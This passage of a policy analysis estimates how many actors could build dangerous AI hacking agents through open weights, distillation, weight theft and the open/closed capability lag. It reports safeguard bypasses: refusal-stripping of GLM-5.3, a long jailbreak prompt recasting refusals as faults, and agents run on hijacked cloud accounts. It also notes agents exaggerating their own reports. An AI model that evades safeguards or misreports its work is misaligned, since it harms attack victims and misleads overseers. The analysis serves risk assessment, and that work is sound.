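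The fine-tuned gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. In both areas, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have made slightly more biological capability available, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

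The researchers probably had more skill and computing power than most attackers would, which makes the result more reassuring. But attackers have years to work on a released model, and they can use scaffolds that didn't exist in 2025.

The study's results also can't be extended to later open-weight models, because fine-tuning builds on what a model can already do. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was only some months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index, and those models were far ahead of o3. Someone fine-tuning GLM-5.3 therefore starts well above the level that OpenAI's researchers failed to reach with gpt-oss. Developers can still use OpenAI's method, but they would have to repeat it for each new model.

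If developers judge each new model only by how much it adds to the open-weight models people can already download, they could approve ten releases that each add a little but together add a lot.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can give someone much of a closed model's ability without its weights. The technique is legitimate, and developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and most other providers of closed models ban customers from using it to build competing models.

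In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The exchanges focused on reasoning, programming and tool use, the skills that make a model useful in an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

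Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has published its conclusions, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also supports export controls on AI chips and presented its findings as an argument for them.

CNN asked all three companies for comment, but its article on the day of the accusation included no reply (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek had also not commented publicly on a similar accusation from OpenAI earlier that month.

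In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang's article went to press (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). They quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as comparing the accusation to kicking away the ladder.

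In September several US agencies jointly warned about distillation. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself but objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, so defending the technique does little to settle the dispute.

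The outputs are cheap. If each exchange produced an average of 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would cost about $640,000 at Fable 5.2's output price. MiniMax's share would be $520,000, less than half a percent of the $141 million it disclosed spending in a year on computing for research and development.

DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would contain only 150 million tokens, while developers pre-train large models on trillions. That is too little data to explain most of DeepSeek's progress, though carefully chosen examples can make a difference in post-training. Anthropic claims that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't establish that.

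Distillation mostly helps organisations that are already close to building a capable model, rather than a programmer with a laptop, because a strong student model still requires a strong base model and a lot of training. If a provider recognises that accounts are being used for distillation, it can ban them, but it can't recall the answers they collected or control the new model. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, people who couldn't have distilled a model themselves can download it.

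### Theft of weights

People have leaked model weights before. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to break into a leading developer's most protected systems.

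It is unclear whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. A government that had done so would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it or might not announce it. The most likely thieves are probably intelligence services, employees with access to the weights and a few very skilled criminal groups, but this is a guess.

Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and a closed model of similar size would take just as long. A developer can make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take two weeks, giving the developer more time to notice.

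Someone who stole a model's weights would have roughly the same running costs as someone using an open-weight model of the same size, and the developer would no longer control the model. The provider's filters wouldn't come with the weights. Since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, a thief who stole the weights behind the public product would also get the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. If the thief published the weights, anyone with a suitable server could use them.

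### The steps between scaffolding and training

Scaffolding an existing model and training a frontier one are the two ends of a range of options, which differ in price and in how many actors could use them. Around ten million people could start an agent through an API, for about $10. Hosting a large open-weight model costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. Light fine-tuning adds hundreds or thousands of dollars and requires some knowledge of training, and teaching a model new skills can add $100,000 or more. Serious distillation requires a company that can run large training jobs, and perhaps only dozens have the money and staff. About five developers are training frontier models.

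Cost alone doesn't determine how many actors could get a model through gated access or theft. Gated access costs little, but the provider decides who gets it. Theft could cost less than training a model, but few people have the skill or position to steal one.

Let $A_k$ be the set of actors who can take route $k$ (training from scratch is also a route), and let $C_{h,k}$ be the greatest capability for harm $h$ that the route offers. The number of actors who could build a dangerous agent is then

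$$N_h = \left|\bigcup_{k\,:\,C_{h,k} \ge D_h} A_k\right|.$$

The number of actors includes everyone who can reach the danger level by at least one route, with each actor counted once. The easiest route usually contributes most of the total. If ordinary API access is enough for some harm, the number is in the millions, and restrictions on distillation hardly change it. If the provider's filters bring ordinary access below the danger level, the next easiest route determines the number, which might be fine-tuning an open-weight model. A safeguard on one route therefore excludes only the actors who can't use another.

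| Route | Who can use it | Cost | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API access | Almost anyone in a country the provider serves; others through resellers | About $10 for the 200-call job | Prompts, outputs and account details | Yes, but banned users may return under other names |
| Gated access | People and organisations the provider has vetted | For Mythos 5.2, the same as ordinary access to Fable 5.2 | Usually the same, plus verified identities | Yes, and a government can order it |
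| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable server or a hosting account | About $72 an hour to run Kimi K3 | Nothing, unless it also hosts the model | No |
| Fine-tuning open weights | People who can also run a training job | From hundreds of dollars to $100,000 or more | Nothing | No |
| Distillation | Organisations that can train a large model | Perhaps under $1 million for the outputs, plus the training | The requests, if it recognises the pattern | It can ban accounts, but the answers and the new model remain |
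| Theft of weights | Probably some governments, insiders and very skilled criminals | Unknown for the theft; afterwards as for open weights | Possibly the break-in, but no later use | No |

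## How soon freely available models reach the closed frontier

Open weights are the only route to a dangerous agent that almost anyone can take and that no developer can shut off after release. The number of dangerous actors they add depends on how capable the best open-weight model is. In most tests, the best models have been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later.

That delay is the lag. If $t_{\text{closed}}(c)$ is the date when the first closed model reached capability $c$, and $t_{\text{open}}(c)$ the date when the first open-weight model did, then

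$$L(c) = t_{\text{open}}(c) - t_{\text{closed}}(c).$$

Evaluators usually estimate the lag by finding the closed model whose test scores are about the same as a new open-weight model's and comparing their release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Government evaluators in two countries rated its hacking ability about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, so the lag was a little over four months.

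The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. If no open-weight model improved on GLM-5.2 over the summer, then by late August the best one only matched a closed model from early February, nearly seven months earlier. The release of GLM-5.3 then shortened the lag again. An evaluator who measures only on days when open-weight models are released will report a shorter lag than one who averages over the whole year. Neither will count the time a developer has a closed model internally before announcing it.

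### The general lag

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, as measured by its general capabilities index. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month estimate may be too low. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5, so 8 points seem to represent more than four months of progress. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, from August 2025. But the margin of error for a single model on this index is about ten points wide, more than the 8-point gap, so comparing one pair of models can't establish much.

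### The lag in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, but it's hard to say by how much because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models.

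One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

The other kind of test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which an agent had to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

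The best closed models were well past this level by then. In May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The open-weight models were much cheaper, though. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, but repeated attempts won't get it past a step it can't do at all.

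The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed these models by about four months in hacking and six months overall.

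| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

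None of the cyber figures can be used to estimate other dangers, and AISI warns against using its own that way. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions and found that it answers more of them, and in more detail, than American models do. But the test measured the model's willingness to answer, not the accuracy of its answers.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to vetted organisations. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Anyone could download the weights from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

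Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2 and didn't train a new base model for it. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Anyone trying to predict dangerous open-weight models by watching for huge pre-training runs would have had no warning of this one.

A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants.

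*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test built from known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a harder test with 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, it reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, although a score of 4% amounts to very few successes.

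Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on more realistic work. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

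GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but its safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights, and estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. Other people posted modified versions within days of GLM-5.3's release.

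In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October, the lag was 6 to 7 months.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the 13 scenarios, which were based on real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a way in, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own tools.

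No open-weight model had done better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests, but closed models had. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another in which closed models completed 12 of 12. The scenarios differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

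### Near parity in one test, half a year in another

Anthropic's and CAISI's results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with Mythos Preview, which was almost five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out. That suggests a lag of about five months. CAISI found a large difference in scores because it compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, but its estimate of the lag is similar.

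A big difference in scores can also reflect a short lag if the frontier has just jumped. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%, but just two months before Mythos Preview, the best closed models were about as good as GLM-5.2. AISI notes that the short lag it measured doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated much of that jump in building exploits, but Irregular's results suggest that it hasn't in carrying out whole attacks.

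Easy tests make models look equal. The same CAISI assessment has these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Bug reports from real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
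| Building browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although the first two rows alone might suggest that it had caught up. Z.ai had rated its programming between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI never published PortBench, so developers can't have trained on the answers.

The choice of test probably also explains two favourable results from June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep, two companies that make security tools, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. A model can do both without completing an attack, and many of the bugs used in such tests come from public code. Irregular examined successful attempts by GLM-5.3 to find bugs planted in open-source code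 and found that in roughly 80% of them the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so a test made of familiar code partly compares what the models remember. That memory also helps an attacker whose target runs open-source software, but it's less useful against a company's private code.

Evaluators also score the same test differently. According to Vonk, CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives partial credit, while Anthropic scores every attempt and counts only complete exploits. By CAISI's method, GLM-5.3 scored 61% on ExploitBench and the best American model scored 100%. Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 on the same test is 12% (50 of 410).

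Long tasks show a larger gap partly because small differences multiply. Suppose one model gets past each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. In a test of single steps they would look almost the same. Over 32 steps, their chances of finishing without a failure are

$$0.98^{32} \approx 52\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{32} \approx 19\%.$$

Real agents can retry a failed step, which reduces the difference. A single hard step can also stop the weaker model altogether, and GLM-5.2's sudden stall after step 11 looks more like that. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, the cause may be too little reinforcement learning on long tasks.

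A better scaffold might close some of the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. But Irregular found a large gap with different scenarios, so the larger lag on long attacks is probably real.

How far open models lag behind the best closed models matters little to many attackers, because they can't use those closed models at full strength. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who couldn't pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetting may therefore have found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest model they could use for building exploits on the day it came out.

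People can get past closed models' safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of methods for getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each method worked on many kinds of request. But a closed model's developer can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

### What defenders can do with the time

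During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models have better models than most attackers. AISI calls this period preparation time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

Defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Through Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Organisations without access can also prepare by installing updates quickly, turning off services they don't need and making it hard for an intruder in one part of the network to reach the rest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to take such basic measures and to use AI in their own defence.

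After somebody finds a flaw, it remains a risk until the maintainers write a fix and everyone who uses the software installs it. Suppose an organisation gets access eight weeks after the announcement and finds a serious flaw four weeks later. The maintainers take six weeks to fix it, and most users install the fix within another eight. Most users would then be protected 26 weeks after the announcement, but GLM-5.3 arrived after about 20. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3's release.

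The last part of this process, between the publication of a fix and its installation, is called the patch gap. A published fix can help attackers by showing where the flaw was, so fixing more flaws also gives them more hints. ExploitBench imitates this situation by giving the model both the vulnerable program and the fix. A model like GLM-5.3 makes the patch gap more dangerous because attackers can build exploits faster, while users still take just as long to update.

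Preparation time also varies widely. A company that makes a browser can send a fix to most of its users within days, so a lag of four to seven months may be plenty. That lag may be far too short for operators of hospital equipment or industrial machinery, who may need months to test an update. Some of their software no longer has a maintainer.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate,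 because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its models.

### Whether the feared harm arrived

In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, expected "chaos" if attackers had it. Anthropic wrote the same month that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities could be severe.

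Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release is weak evidence of what would happen if criminals had an equally capable model without them.

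The release of GLM-5.3 came closer to testing that. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but through an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little seemed to have happened, though its weights had been public for over a month.

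A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. People began to call it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gives more credit to the people who predicted a period of instability.

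Lambert still thinks that some of the warnings were exaggerated, and notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack. He cites Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, but this seems to be a weak obstacle because criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades.

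A bigger problem with Lambert's original argument is that defenders had already had nearly five months with Mythos Preview, and had found thousands of flaws, when GLM-5.3 came out in late August. In April they would have had no head start. A quiet September is therefore much weaker evidence about releasing such a model in April than about releasing it after defenders have had time to prepare, and it may even show that the preparation worked.

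The events of October don't confirm the warnings either. A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is what a successful defensive effort would produce. None of the incidents Lambert describes comes with evidence that the attackers used GLM-5.3, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. Clear evidence may be slow to appear, because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine leaves no record with Z.ai like the one that exposed the GTG-1002 campaign to Anthropic, and investigators of a break-in may never learn whether a model was used, or which one.

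## Which threshold sets the number of actors

By the end of August 2026, anyone who could rent a large server could run GLM-5.3. How many dangerous agents this made possible depends on what else an operator needs and how much capability the harm requires.

The argument that the scaffolding threshold sets the number of actors has three premises:

1. Many people can build and run agents.
2. A sufficiently capable model is available to them without effective limits, or soon will be.
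3. Scaffolding that model is enough to reach the danger level.

If all three premises are true of some harm, about as many actors can build the dangerous agent as can scaffold a model, and it hardly matters that only about five developers train frontier models. But the premises have to be true of the same harm. A break-in that took weeks of skilled supervision doesn't show that the ten million people who could run a $10 job could carry one out.

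### Operating skill and money

Most people who can start an agent can't keep a difficult attack going for weeks, because they lack the skill or the money.

Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a case that seems to support this objection. The attacker sent instructions over a messaging app to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent searched the internet for targets, downloaded published exploits and tried them without further help. It found 84 exposed servers running one vulnerable program, judged that only one might be open to attack, and failed to break into it. Its other attacks also failed. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

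Three successes in 460 is a success rate of about 0.65%. At that rate, a human attacking 84 servers would come away with nothing

$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{460}\right)^{84} \approx 58\%$$

of the time. The targets ran different software, so the comparison is rough, but the agent's failure on those servers doesn't show that it was worse than its operator.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports a later case that went better for the attacker, in which an agent running on DeepSeek Flash spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data center. The operator got past the model's safeguards with a prompt of about 78,000 characters that described refusals as faults in the system. The operator chose a range of addresses, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go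 on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

Malbear Labs, which discovered the operation, based its account on session transcripts and the agent's own reports. It may not have checked the agent's larger claims with the victims, and agents exaggerate, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Some of the targets were also poorly secured. Two of the flaws the agent exploited had been public for years, and a database of patient records still had its default password.

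In both cases, researchers found the attacker because the operation's files were open to the internet. Researchers rarely see the transcripts of careful attackers, so the public record probably makes operators look less competent than they are. The record also suggests that a careless operator can already keep an agent working inside a real network for two weeks.

Money is less of an obstacle than the price of hardware suggests. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that people who run models on their own machines are usually limited to small ones. They can rent a server instead, and some attackers use servers that other people pay for. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's security analysts handled several cases where intruders broke into cloud accounts and ran models at the owner's expense.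 The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, enough to pay for two months of the heavy agent use described earlier. Underground shops resell this stolen access.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent designed to run entirely on hijacked models. Its instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The security company Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy server that never ran the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it worked.

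Attackers also use scaffolds that other people wrote. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a public security-testing agent, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Google's analysts found that such programs can exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics, but leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Requirements for skill and money therefore cut the number of actors capable of hard attacks from millions to perhaps 10,000, on the earlier estimate. That is still 2,000 times the number of frontier developers, so the objection doesn't show that the ability to train a frontier model sets the number of actors.

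### Gated access and the lag

The best hacking models are available only to vetted users, and the models that anyone can download trail them by four to seven months. Someone who wants to attack a well-defended target today may have no suitable model.

Models capable of less demanding harms are already public. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network autonomously is no longer limited to a few closed models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading agent that runs entirely on a locally hosted open-weight model, so no provider can block it.

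Access controls on frontier models can also fail. Google's analysts found an exposed server with an agent that compares popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it. The operator had connected the agent to several frontier models as well as local ones.

For harms that require more capable models than today's open-weight ones, the premise that a capable model will be available is a forecast. It depends on somebody continuing to publish strong models, which Alibaba and Meta have already become less willing to do. If every leading publisher stopped, falling training costs would still let more developers train a model of a given capability, but probably over years. Supporters of the argument who say that a capable model will "soon" be available should therefore say which model they expect and who will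 publish it.

### Agent skill in the weights

Developers now train much of an agent's skill into the model, so a scaffold can't improve a weak model much. This seems to suggest that the training threshold sets the number of actors who could build a dangerous agent.

But anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the skills it learned in training. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over its predecessor to post-training, and people who could never have done that training got those gains by downloading the weights. The need for such training therefore limits outsiders only until they can use a model that already has enough agent skill.

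Outsiders can do well with the models available to them. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Tenzai's staff are professionals, so the result is better evidence of what skilled attackers can do than of what beginners can do.

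Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company A Security put seven models in the same four-agent scaffold. The models had to exploit flaws it had planted in newly written web applications, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five closed models did better than GLM-5.3 on average. Each application had only 14 flaws, so the gap between the top two models is one flaw per application. A Security sells security software, and it didn't test any of Anthropic's models.

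Neither result provides much evidence about long attacks, in which GLM-5.3 fell well short of closed models in Irregular's tests. Real networks may be harder to attack than the UK AI Security Institute's simulated ones, which had no active defenders (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

The scaffolding premise is therefore true only when the freely available model is already close to the danger level.

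### A simple model

An actor can build a dangerous agent if the capability of the best model it can use freely, plus the capability its scaffold adds, reaches the danger level.

It helps to measure capability in months of progress at the closed frontier. At time $t$, the best closed model has capability $t$. Outsiders, meaning everyone without full access to that model, have to use one that is $L$ months behind, with capability $t - L$. The trainers' scaffold adds $s_T$ months and the outsiders' scaffold adds $s_O$. If the danger level is $D$, the trainers can build the agent when

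$$t + s_T \ge D,$$

and outsiders can build it when

$$t - L + s_O \ge D.$$

Unless outsiders' scaffolds are better by more than the whole lag, there are three cases:

| Danger level, after adding the scaffolds | Who can build the agent |
|---|---|
| Above every model | Nobody |
| Between the best freely available model and the best closed one | The trainers, and people with full access to their models |
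| Below both | The same people, and everyone who can run a freely available model |

In the middle case, about five developers could build a dangerous agent, along with perhaps several thousand vetted users and anyone who has stolen the weights. If the best freely available model is capable enough to be dangerous, about 10,000 more actors could build one when the harm takes a month of expert supervision, and millions more could when a cheap, simple agent is enough.

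The number of actors can rise suddenly because a single release of a model's weights makes it available to everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such a release as exposing the model to every tier of actor at once, with no way to exclude some of them. It concludes that open-weight models may need lower capability thresholds than closed ones, whose developers can screen users.

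Outsiders differ in skill, so $s_O$ varies among them, and less able operators have to wait for a better model. Freely available models improve in steps, with each release, so the number of actors who could build a dangerous agent can jump instead of rising gradually. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the hacking ability of closed models from early February, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched a closed model from early April at building exploits. The best freely available model therefore advanced about two months on the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If outsiders' abilities had differed by less than two months' worth of progress, that release could have carried all of them past the danger level.

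A better scaffold for a model that people have already downloaded could have the same effect.

### How long trainers are alone

The trainers reach the danger level at time $D - s_T$, and outsiders reach it at $D + L - s_O$. The difference is the trainers-only period:

$$W = L - (s_O - s_T).$$

Suppose the lag is six months. If outsiders' scaffolds are worth two months more than the trainers', the period lasts

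$$6 - 2 = 4 \text{ months}.$$

If outsiders' scaffolds are worth two months less, it lasts

$$6 + 2 = 8 \text{ months}.$$

A difference in scaffolds that looks small beside the cost of training can therefore double the time that defenders have.

Trainers can copy any scaffold that outsiders publish, so they should fall behind only when an attacker keeps a good scaffold secret or when they don't test the public ones. A criminal group with a scaffold for one kind of banking software might well be ahead of them on that software. If such a scaffold gave an advantage of more than six months, $W$ would be negative, and outsiders could have the dangerous agent before any developer had seen one. Studies of scaffolds don't suggest an advantage that large across many tasks, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to exclude for a single task.

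Months of progress are an uneven unit, because a model like Mythos Preview can advance the frontier more in a day than it had advanced in the previous two months. The formula shows how the lag and the scaffolds combine, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast.

### Fixed and relative danger levels

So far $D$ has stayed the same while models improved. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls goals of this kind fixed-capability targets and contrasts them with frontier targets, which concern only the best systems at any moment. The ability to help a novice create smallpox is a fixed capability. As that ability gets cheaper, a government would have to monitor more and more people to contain it.

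For other harms, the danger depends on how well the targets are defended. A given hacking agent is less of a threat to a bank that has used a better model to find and fix its security flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm a capability causes, however widely it has spread, because controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. In the simple model, this adaptation raises $D$.

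Let defenders raise the danger level by $r$ months for every month of frontier progress, so that $D$ becomes $D_0 + rt$. The trainers-only period is then

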